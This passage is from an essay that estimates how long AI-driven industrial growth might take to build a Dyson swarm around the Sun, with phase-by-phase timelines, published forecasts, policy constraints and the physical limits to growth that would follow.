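Central planning might also work better than it has in the past. One reader of the discussion objected that even a superintelligent planner might struggle to learn what people want, which prices now reveal. This is a good objection for an economy that serves consumers, but planners would need to know much less about people's tastes in an economy that mostly makes steel and machinery for its own expansion.

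Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a country with twice a rival's output could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken roughly 30 years to double, but they also gained three decades of new inventions in that time. A country that only copies its factories would have twice as many of the same weapons, so the comparison works only if the larger economy also does much more research.

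### Laws, treaties and deliberate slowdowns

Forethought accepts that none of the three stages of automation it describes is inevitable, because people may choose not to expand industry beyond some point. How much a law would slow growth depends on whether it delays construction or limits how much anyone may build.

Delays do limited damage because firms can make up for slow planning approval by applying for more plants at once, as with chip plants that take years to build. The applications would overwhelm most planning offices, but waiting for approval wouldn't tie up any steel. A lawsuit that stops work on half-built plants does more damage because it ties up the steel already in them. In Binder's calculation, with equipment lags of about five weeks, raising the average lag for buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 13 months to 17.

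A fixed limit would slow growth much more. If governments allowed new industry equal to a tenth of today's economy each year, the first doubling would take 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40. Forethought describes Binder's result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, but that result cannot hold under limits on land, waste heat or the total number of plants.

Binder replies that such limits would not hold everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States and China both refused, they would still have to stop every other country. Binder writes that the profits would be too large for everyone to refuse: "Someone would say yes." Suppose 20 countries could each build an automated economy and each was 90 percent likely to refuse. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them refused would be only 12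 percent.

In the early years, a few governments that controlled essential supplies could slow down everyone else. Davidson points out that no country can make everything it needs. For example, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Those governments would lose this power as other countries completed their own supply chains, so growth would be easiest to restrain before the first few doublings.

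Vasco Grilo's complaint that the analysis in Moorhouse's interview with Binder shows possibility rather than likelihood is especially fair here. Input-output tables can't show whether governments would allow the building. Competition gives governments a motive to allow it, but that doesn't establish how often they would. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to such growth, including regulation, and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strongly regulators would respond.

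A treaty would need a way to check that countries were complying. MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress, and other Forethought researchers have discussed automated arms inspections that would not reveal confidential information. Heavy industry should be easier to monitor than software, because solar farms and steel mills are visible in satellite images. Limits on waste heat would need a treaty more than most other limits would, because each country would gain all the output from its own factories but suffer only part of the warming.

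Existing space law would settle little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or planets, but leaves unclear who owns the material that miners remove. Since 2015, American law has let companies keep what they extract. Neither law was written with the removal of a whole planet in mind. Other countries would have good reason to object to a swarm, because a full swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block our sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

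People might also slow growth for safety. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption usually matters less to them and staying alive matters more. But Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that new goods can reverse this by giving people more to spend on. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that competition between the United States and China would override normal safety considerations. He also said it would be a "terrifying path" for AI developers to pause on their own at the last minute, even though this leads to the good ending in the AI 2027 scenario.

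### What history shows

Rich countries have sometimes chosen to build less than they could. In *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast*, the journalist Derek Thompson describes the 1970s as a turning point, when the United States passed a great many laws in response to the harms of earlier building and growth. Building became harder, but the country remained the world's largest economy.

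States that fell far behind in technology often did much worse. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade for over two centuries until American warships forced them to open ports in 1854. China lost a war to Britain in 1842 even though it had the larger economy, which suggests better ships and guns can matter more than total output. Poorer countries also took a very long time to catch up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Mali's case illustrates the harm of being left behind, but Mali did not choose this, so we can't infer from it whether deliberate restraint would last.

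Farming is an older example of a change that spread whether or not people wanted its results. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses how it produced a world that few people would have chosen. Assadi considers three ways to avoid a repeat: world government, strong global coordination, and technology that makes defence easier than attack. Such technology would let a slow-growing country stay safe beside a much larger one without needing anyone's agreement.

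The modern examples of successful restraint come from a world where countries fell behind slowly. A country that grows one percentage point a year more slowly than an equally large rival takes about 69 years to fall to half the rival's size, which leaves plenty of time to change course. In Binder's example of two countries, falling to half the rival's size takes less than two years.

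## How many years from automated supply chains to a swarm

The estimates below assume that nobody stops the expansion and that the owners of the machines want a swarm. The owners would have to close the supply chain, expand industry on Earth, set up a seed industry in space, expand that, and assemble the collectors. The estimates cover the time from when AI can do all the mental work that production requires to when collectors capture nearly all of the Sun's light.

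### The five phases

Closing the supply chain will take until robots have learned the remaining jobs in mining, manufacturing, construction and power supply, and there are enough robots to do them. Binder expects capable robots soon after AI masters remote work, so the fast case is two years. Lee thinks people could still be needed for decades because of unwritten knowledge and awkward repairs, so the slow case is 30 years. The middle case of seven years is a guess between the two.

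Industry on Earth then doubles six times, about as much as it could grow on fusion or power from space while keeping the planet habitable. The first doubling is slow because today's economy has too few machine makers and steel mills. After that, the fast case uses a doubling time of eight months, the slower end of Binder's range for production methods chosen for robots. The middle case uses 18 months because people would consume part of the output. The slow case uses three years because, on top of that consumption, new buildings also take two years to come into use.

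Engineers can design and test the first space factories while industry on Earth is still growing, so the set-up phase covers only the time between a mass landing on the Moon and steady copying. NASA's 1980 seed needed a year to unpack, and the six generations in Metzger's plan take 12 years. By this stage, Starships might make a million flights a year, or about 2,700 a day, which is a hundred times the rate in Forethought's fastest scenario. For comparison, airlines make more than 100,000 flights a day, according to Fortune (2026). The rocket fuel would take about 1.6 terawatts, roughly 0.1% of the energy that industry would be using by then.

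Those flights could land enough seeds to use about 0.4 terawatts, which would have to double 50 times to reach the Sun's output. Only about 30 of those doublings require more machinery, because collector film weighs far less per watt than the factories that make it. After 30 doublings, factories like NASA's seed, which makes its own weight in a working year, would use a millionth of the Sun's output and weigh 2.2 × 10^19 kilograms. If they then switched to making film, they could produce the 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms needed for the one-micrometre iron swarm in about 15 years.

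This last stretch is final assembly, and on Mercury the heat limit also constrains it. The middle case assumes that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting the iron film, so lifting takes 13 years, and adds a two-year lag. The fast case assumes that half of the energy goes into lifting, so lifting takes 17 months, and adds a six-month lag and two more doublings of machinery. The slow case assumes film as heavy as Binder's solar panels, which takes 160 years to lift.

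| Phase | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the supply chain | 2 years | 7 years | 30 years |
| Growth on Earth, 6 doublings | First in 2.5 years, then 8 months each; lag 3 months; **6 years** | First in 4 years, then 18 months each; lag 6 months; **12 years** | First in 8 years, then 3 years each; lag 2 years; **23 years** |
| Setting up in space, all delay | 1 year | 4 years | 12 years |
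| Growth in space, 30 doublings | 4 months each; lag 3 months; **10 years** | 1 year each; lag 1 year; **30 years** | 3 years each; lag 2 years; **90 years** |
| Final assembly | Lag 6 months; **3 years** | Lag 2 years; **15 years** | Lag 5 years; **165 years** |
| Total | 22 years | 68 years | 320 years |

The doubling times already include the lags. In the middle case, for example, the lag is one year, so a machine in space must make its own weight in new machinery about every nine months for industry to double every year.

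None of the three totals is a forecast. The fast case requires everything to go well, including untested parts of the design, and the slow case requires every phase to go badly. A mix of fast and slow phases is more likely, though the phases are not independent. AI good enough to close the supply chain quickly would probably also be good at designing lunar factories.

### Which assumption matters most

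The next table starts from the middle case and changes one phase at a time.

| Phase changed | Total with its fast value | Total with its slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the supply chain | 63 years | 91 years |
| Growth on Earth | 62 years | 79 years |
| Setting up in space | 65 years | 76 years |
| Growth in space | 48 years | 128 years |
| Final assembly | 56 years | 218 years |

Heavy collectors cause the longest delay, adding 150 years. But an industry facing 160 years of lifting would have a very strong reason to make thinner film or to mine asteroids, which don't have Mercury's heat problem. The limit set by the doubling time in space is harder to avoid. That doubling time is also the least certain of the growth rates, because no factory has ever made a useful machine from lunar soil.

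Doubling times on Earth, for which there is by far the best evidence, matter much less. Even the slow value adds only 11 years.

### Why 44 doublings at one rate gives the wrong answer

The middle case takes 68 years, with a doubling time of one year in space. Applying that doubling time to all 44 doublings would give only 44 years.

The simple sum makes two errors, which partly cancel out. It leaves out the time the first space industry would need to catch up with the one on Earth that launched it, which would be about 12 doublings larger. It also leaves out how little extra machinery the last 20 doublings of captured power need, since they come from spreading film.

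The simple sum also leaves out delays, so it becomes less accurate as the assumed growth gets faster. In the middle case, closing the supply chain, the first doubling on Earth, setting up in space and final assembly take 30 years in total. If each of the other 35 doublings took only a month, the whole process would still take 33 years, but the simple sum would give less than four.

Some of the shortest estimates are weak because they assume that a working colony already exists and can get rid of its heat. For example, a million-tonne colony that doubled every month would match the mass of Mercury after 48 doublings, or four years.

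### Christiano's figures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave some of the earliest numbers from a named forecaster. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere". Christiano put the chance at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040.

An AI might be capable of building a swarm decades before one exists, so it matters whether Christiano meant the capability or the finished swarm. Christiano found the question's wording slightly odd, because building a sphere depends on a civilisation's physical infrastructure, and took it to mean using about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Christiano reasoned that to get there by 2030, AI would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years, which leaves a couple of years for the industrial growth.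 The figures therefore seem to include most or all of the construction, even though the question was about capability.

Christiano didn't put much weight on these numbers. They were already six to nine months old, and he told Patel that they were made up and that another set of made-up numbers in the same conversation would imply about 60 percent by 2040. The size of the task is unclear too. Christiano also described it as growth by "a factor of a billion" from today, which is 30 doublings, but reaching a billion times the sunlight on Earth would take about 43.

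The timeline of a couple of years is the hardest part to defend. Fitting 43 doublings into two years means one every 17 days, with no pause for the move into space. Binder's thin-film solar grid might double that fast, but it only supplies power, and the robots and chip plants would have to keep up. Even the fast case above takes 22 years, so a 15 percent chance by 2030 looks much too high if it refers to a working swarm, though it was quite reasonable as a forecast of AI that could plan one.

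### Other forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, as quoted by Epoch AI, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop, within "a year or two", technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. This forecast covers the time needed for invention, counted from when superhuman AI exists. A working design for a lunar factory could appear in the first year, but the factory could still need decades of copying. Cotra also thinks AI could probably sustain itself without human labour within ten years, a milestone closer to the end of the first phase in the table.

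On Forethought's podcast, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the natural resources that would limit them, but they don't give a date for a swarm. It would be a mistake to estimate one by multiplying 44 doublings by a week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress decades of technological development into years or months. That could shorten the design work in every phase, but it would do less to shorten the time a furnace takes to heat up or a spacecraft takes to reach Mercury.

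Forecasting sites keep capability and existence apart better than most interviews do. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* was prompted by Christiano's figures. A separate series of questions, which includes *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2110?*, requires a structure that can harness at least 1 percent of the Sun's output. Prices in April 2025 were:

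| By | An AI could build one | One exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 percent | 2 percent |
| 2040 | 40 percent | 4 percent |
| 2050 | 49 percent | 9 percent |

The gap is wide, as it should be, but one trader complained that "capable" was hard to define because humans are arguably capable already and would just take a long time.

As of December 2025, Manifold's market *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* put the probability of a sphere by 2049 at 4 percent, of one later this century at 21 percent, and of none by 2200 at 59 percent. These odds deserve little trust because only a handful of people had traded, and traders have little reason to correct the odds on a bet that pays out play money in 2200.

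Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts without betting, has a question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* In November 2025, the question's 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3 percent. Forecasters on a related question expected humanity to use 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, which is about 48 terawatts, or a little more than double today's use. That is close to Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling. The two Metaculus forecasts are consistent, since an economy that has doubled once has barely started on the phases that lead to a swarm.

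In the forum thread *Which occurs first*, Gabe Weil bet that real GDP would rise fivefold before there was a Dyson sphere. Another participant thought that building the sphere would imply growth far beyond fivefold. This must be right in physical terms, because industry in the middle case passes five times its present size after about 13 years, long before it makes any film. Weil could lose only if measured GDP did not reflect the growth, which is more plausible than it sounds.

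### When the clock could start

The count of years here starts when AI can automate all white-collar work, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that this will happen before 2028. It also forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Neither milestone requires robots.

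Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

Their forecasts have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large shift came in November, when Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that change in *Quickly, There's No Time* and agrees with its direction,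 but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Christiano has also become more worried. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks with clear right answers. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and the gap grew between June and October. This is a good reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt one in the early 2030s, because AI is still improving on real tasks.

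Ege Erdil has long predicted much later dates, but has moved them earlier. When Erdil and Barnett compared their views in 2025, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to take about 30 years, down from 40 years in 2023. By late November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research would speed itself up enormously within three years, even without more computing power, while Kokotajlo thought this more than 50 percent likely. Erdil expects AI to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027. That would be early evidence on how long the supply chain will take to close.

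The AI timelines of Erdil and the AI Futures Project can lead to swarm dates only five years apart. If AI can do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, the middle case ends in 2096. If Erdil's 2040 date includes physical work, as full automation normally does, the supply chain is already closed by then and the middle case ends in 2101. Assuming slow rather than fast growth in space changes the end date by 80 years.

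Matthew Barnett raised a separate doubt in the 2025 conversation. He was only 70 or 80 percent sure that the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year, even if AI could match people at everything and ran cheaply. The table of phases does not account for this doubt, because it assumes that growth follows once the machines can do the work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic effects to take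 decades.

Their argument is strongest for closing the supply chain, when mines, utilities and chip plants with human managers have to hand over their work. The slow case's 30 years might even be too short for that. The argument is much weaker for the Moon, which has no existing organisations to change, although people would still have to permit and pay for the first landing.

### How hard the technology is to develop

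People who forecast a swarm tend to argue carefully for their date for AI but give hardly any argument for the short gap they expect between AI and the swarm. JS Denain and Anson Ho made this complaint in Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, in a piece that gives their own views rather than Epoch AI's. They argue that growth rates can't supply the missing argument, because we could know that GDP had risen a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone could build a self-copying probe.

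They propose three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do. It might, for instance, replace any remote worker while running on a single H100 chip. The assumptions should also cover how many such workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
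3. Work out the time or the resources that such AI would need to develop the technology.

The time needed to set up a lunar factory would depend largely on testing. Suppose a bearing made from lunar alloys needs ten rounds of redesign, and each round takes six months of running in dust and vacuum. Ten successive rounds would take five years, however many AI engineers worked on the bearing. More engineers could reduce the number of rounds by testing many designs at once, and better simulations might replace some rounds. These savings would have to be estimated for each part, and none of the set-up times in the table above is based on such estimates.

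Denain and Ho answer the objection that superintelligence is too strange to model by starting with AI that merely matches top human experts. If a billion such AIs could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs failed, smarter ones might still succeed, but we would at least learn which extra abilities the forecast depends on.

Others object that the future is too uncertain for exploratory engineering to work at all. Tsiolkovsky's calculation about rocket fuels is a good counterexample. The speed a rocket gains is

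Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass with fuel and m₁ the mass without it. Reaching about 8 kilometres a second, the speed needed for a low orbit, requires a rocket that weighs about six times as much full as empty if it burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres a second. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre a second, the ratio is about 3,000. Tsiolkovsky could be wrong about many details of the engine and still be right about the fuel.

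Their other example is Arthur C. Clarke. About 19 years before the technology existed, he worked out that three satellites at fixed points above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world.

We can't judge from two hand-picked successes how often the method works, and Denain and Ho concede that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. The Mercury calculation, which they call a striking example of the method, shows how it can go wrong. Armstrong and Sandberg's energy sums were correct, but their schedule would have heated the planet to about 17,000 kelvin.

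The successful predictions also did not include dates. No one could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that the first rocket would take another 41 years to reach space. Denain and Ho accept that exploratory engineering is better at showing that something can be built than at showing when. Their third step nevertheless requires an estimate of development time, which is harder. Binder's solar grid, for example, has an estimated doubling time of about two weeks once the design works, but that calculation does not cover how long AI would need to develop a perovskite film that survives a year outdoors.

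## Economic growth once the Sun's output is in use

A completed swarm would end exponential growth in energy use, because the Sun's output rises by only about 1 percent every 100 million years. To double its energy supply again, a civilisation would need another star like the Sun. The nearest candidates, in the Alpha Centauri system, are 4.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light would take five and a half years to get there, and its machines might then need decades to build a second swarm. An economy that had been doubling every year would have to slow down abruptly.

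Jupiter's hydrogen is the solar system's other large store of energy. Fusing all of it would release as much energy as the Sun emits in about 70 million years. Industry could burn this fuel faster than the Sun burns its own, but if energy use kept doubling every year, the fuel would last only about 26 years. Heat would probably stop the growth sooner. Radiating a thousand times the Sun's output without running hotter takes a thousand times the area, so a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to expand beyond Neptune's orbit.

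### Expansion at a fixed speed

Suppose that ships leave the Sun in all directions at a speed v, and that stars are spread evenly through space with n stars per unit of volume. After t years the ships have reached every star within a distance vt, which makes

N = (4/3)π × n × v³ × t³

stars. The number grows with the cube of time, and its growth rate is

(dN/dt) / N = 3 / t

| Years since the ships left | Growth per year | Time until the next doubling |
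|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 percent | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 3 percent | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 2,600 years |

After 107 years, this growth would be slower than that of today's world economy, however fast the ships travel. Doubling their speed would put eight times as many stars within reach at every date, but the growth rate at each date would still be 3/t.

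The later rows also overstate growth. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc about a thousand light-years thick. Once the ships have passed the disc's upper and lower edges, they find new stars only along the disc, so the number of stars reached grows with the square of time and the growth rate falls to 2/t. After roughly 100,000 years they would run out of new stars in the disc, and the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away.

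### Six hours of sunlight

The title of Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* refers to the energy needed to send probes to other galaxies, which is about six hours of the Sun's output. Each probe carries a replicator, a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself and larger equipment from local rock. In the six-hour case, it also carries a fusion rocket of about 15 tonnes to stop at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that launchers on the swarm accelerate each probe to 80 percent of the speed of light, which puts 762 million galaxies within reach. They allow two probes per galaxy in case one hits a dust grain.

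Launching all 1.5 billion probes takes 1.4 × 10^30 joules. If the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and the launchers waste half of that power, the launches use the Sun's entire output for six hours. Probes that brake with antimatter could weigh only 5 kilograms and travel at 99 percent of the speed of light. They could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, and launching even 40 probes to each would take under two and a half hours.

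The result depends heavily on the assumption that each replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight by comparison with living things, since an acorn of about a gram can build an oak tree. The same launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight with 500-tonne replicators, which they treat as the upper limit, and about 2,300 years with replicators as heavy as NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. They consider dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets the weakest parts of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies.

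Even if the plan to send out probes works perfectly, it adds nothing to the power available around the Sun. The probes use energy from the Sun and send none back for a very long time. One that left for Andromeda at 80 percent of the speed of light would arrive after about three million years, and its first message home would take another two and a half million. The civilisation as a whole would grow enormously, but the economy near the Sun would not grow as a result.

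Colonists could in principle send matter home. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that colonists who travelled outwards at the speed of light and then shipped matter back could increase the mass of our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, about 2,700-fold. Only about 8 percent of the matter within reach would arrive, because moving it would consume the rest. A 2,700-fold increase is about 11 doublings, which would take billions of years.

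### Getting more from the same energy

An economy with a fixed energy supply could still grow by using the energy better. Computing has the most room for this. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This minimum is called Landauer's limit, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

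Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that a simple calculation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would then allow 3 × 10^19 such calculations per joule. This is about three million times as many as today's chips perform, or 21 or 22 doublings. Chips of the present kind could improve only about 200-fold, partly because arithmetic is not their main use of energy. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), moving a single bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation, and some 200 million times Landauer's limit.

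The limit falls with temperature, so a colder swarm could compute more. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the greatest possible rate as

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the Sun's output, T the temperature of the swarm's radiators and T* that of the Sun's surface. The last bracket is the share of sunlight that a perfect engine could turn into work. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy, or disorder, than the same heat flowing into a body at that temperature.

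At the Earth's distance, a full swarm would run at about 120 °C and could erase up to 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. Moving it 100 times farther out would cool it to about −234 °C and raise the rate roughly 11-fold, but the collectors and radiators would need to cover 10,000 times the area. Wright's earlier paper *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also found strongly diminishing returns to size. Wright finds little or no benefit in nesting swarms so that each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, as some writers have proposed.

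Reversible computing might get around Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state, so it erases almost nothing. Correcting occasional errors still erases bits. Nobody knows how rare engineers could make those errors, so the true ceiling could be far above the one Davidson and colleagues use.

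Sandberg and colleagues propose waiting instead. Space is getting colder as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years each joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits as now. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation does not have to release its heat into empty space. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase a computer's memory until the two reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase depends on the objects, not on the temperature of space. They conclude that waiting brings no gain until a civilisation has used up all the matter it can reach. Even if they are wrong, the gain from waiting averages only one doubling every 14 billion years.

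Better software could do more with the same number of calculations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI software could improve by a factor of about 10^13. However, they call their work a rough research note, and this is its least certain figure. There is much less to gain outside computing, since the best metal plants are already close to the physical minimum.

| Source of further growth | Doublings | Main difficulty |
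|---|---|---|
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 21.5 | Far beyond any present design |
| Better AI software | 43 | Very uncertain estimate |
| A swarm 100 times farther out | 3.4 | 10,000 times the area |
| All the stars in our galaxy | 38 | About 100,000 years of travel |
| All the galaxies within reach | 32 | Billions of years of travel |

The last two rows use the Sun's output for every star, although most stars are much dimmer. The total is about 138 doublings. Adding the 44 needed to reach a full swarm makes 182, which growth of 2 percent a year would use up in about 6,400 years if the ships could somehow keep pace. Industry would probably also have made most of the improvements in chips and software before the swarm was finished, since AI would have been working on them for decades.

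### Value per atom

The writer Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that economic value must have a ceiling in practice, even though, unlike energy or computation, it has no obvious limit. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is 3 × 10^70 times its original size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's whole world. If output doubled every year, it would reach this point within 250 years.

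Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009) made the argument earlier with a faster growth rate. In the passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Hanson doubted that virtual reality, however enjoyable, could provide living standards that high. He concluded that within a million years the economy must grow more slowly than a population could grow.

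Many of Karnofsky's readers replied that creativity can keep improving life without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants this and asks how good life would have to become. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year made up entirely of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

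Karnofsky means growth in everything people value, not in measured GDP, which can diverge from it. New goods matter more to this kind of growth than larger quantities of old ones. In Trammell's example of food and string quartets, each good can bring only a limited amount of satisfaction. If this is true of all goods, wellbeing can keep rising only while people keep inventing new kinds of goods, and each must add more than the last for growth to stay at 2 percent.

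Karnofsky admits that none of this proves such growth is impossible. One commenter on *This Can't Go On* found the link between GDP and atoms unclear. The same discussion quotes a 2009 reply to Hanson in which the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a conjecture that any region of space has a finite number of distinguishable states. If so, one of those states must be the best by any fixed standard, and growth in value must eventually end. But the number of states can be far larger than the number of atoms. For example, 235 atoms with two possible states each have more possible combinations of states than there are atoms in the galaxy. The conjecture therefore does not rule out ten thousand years of growth.

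Karnofsky's argument works better as a challenge to the assumption that today's growth rate will continue. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only about 200 years, which is a poor reason to expect it to last another 10,000.

### A short episode

If these limits are roughly right, fast growth is a brief period between two much slower ones. Output took centuries to double before fast growth began. Once it ends, resources grow at a rate of 3/t or less, and efficiency improves only until it nears its own limits.

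The speed of growth has little effect on the final size of the economy. Doubling every 25 years instead of every year would delay the full swarm by about a thousand years, which is tiny compared with the five billion years the Sun will keep shining. Delay does reduce how many galaxies can be reached, because the universe is expanding. Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could get about 13 billion light-years from home, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by roughly one light-year. This puts about one galaxy a year out of reach, out of 4.1 billion.

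A thousand years would matter enormously to the people living through them. The speed of growth could also change its ceiling indirectly, for example if a race to expand ended in a war that nobody survived.

### Hanson's growth eras and their critics

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, suggests that economic growth has suddenly changed speed before. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that three eras of exponential growth describe the estimates well.

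| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | At least 9.2 so far |

Hanson thought industry was heading towards the 6.3-year doubling time. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years at the time because, in the model, the transition out of the farming era was slow. Each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a similar jump followed, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson noted that even in an era with a two-year doubling time, output would double 20 times in 40 years, and he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

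Reaching a full swarm takes 44 doublings, many more than the 26 or so in the whole table. If the next era lasted only as many doublings as earlier ones, it would end after about eight or nine, roughly where waste heat would stop growth on Earth.

The evidence for the pattern is thin. It rests on 54 data points, and output before modern times is inferred from rough guesses about population. The three eras also provide only two jumps from which to predict the next. Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and using it to predict growth in the twentieth century. It predicted 22-fold growth, but output grew 37-fold, mostly because the model put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

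The main rival account, by David Roodman for the funder Open Philanthropy, has no separate eras. Roodman found that the world economy grew faster as it got larger. In his model the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output and B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. For any B above zero, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. With Roodman's estimates, that date falls in this century.

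Roodman later conceded, in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that growth may have sped up in steps. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it underpredicted the size of the economy in 1820. But he knew of no simple theory that would produce such steps, and he thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little. Garfinkel thinks growth in earlier eras probably didn't follow a clean curve.

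Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, also by Karnofsky, argues that either account makes explosive growth this century plausible, though the account with separate eras supports it somewhat less. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is more cautious and finds it unclear how much weight such trends deserve. An early extrapolation gives good reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s, and the world has a little over eight billion people.
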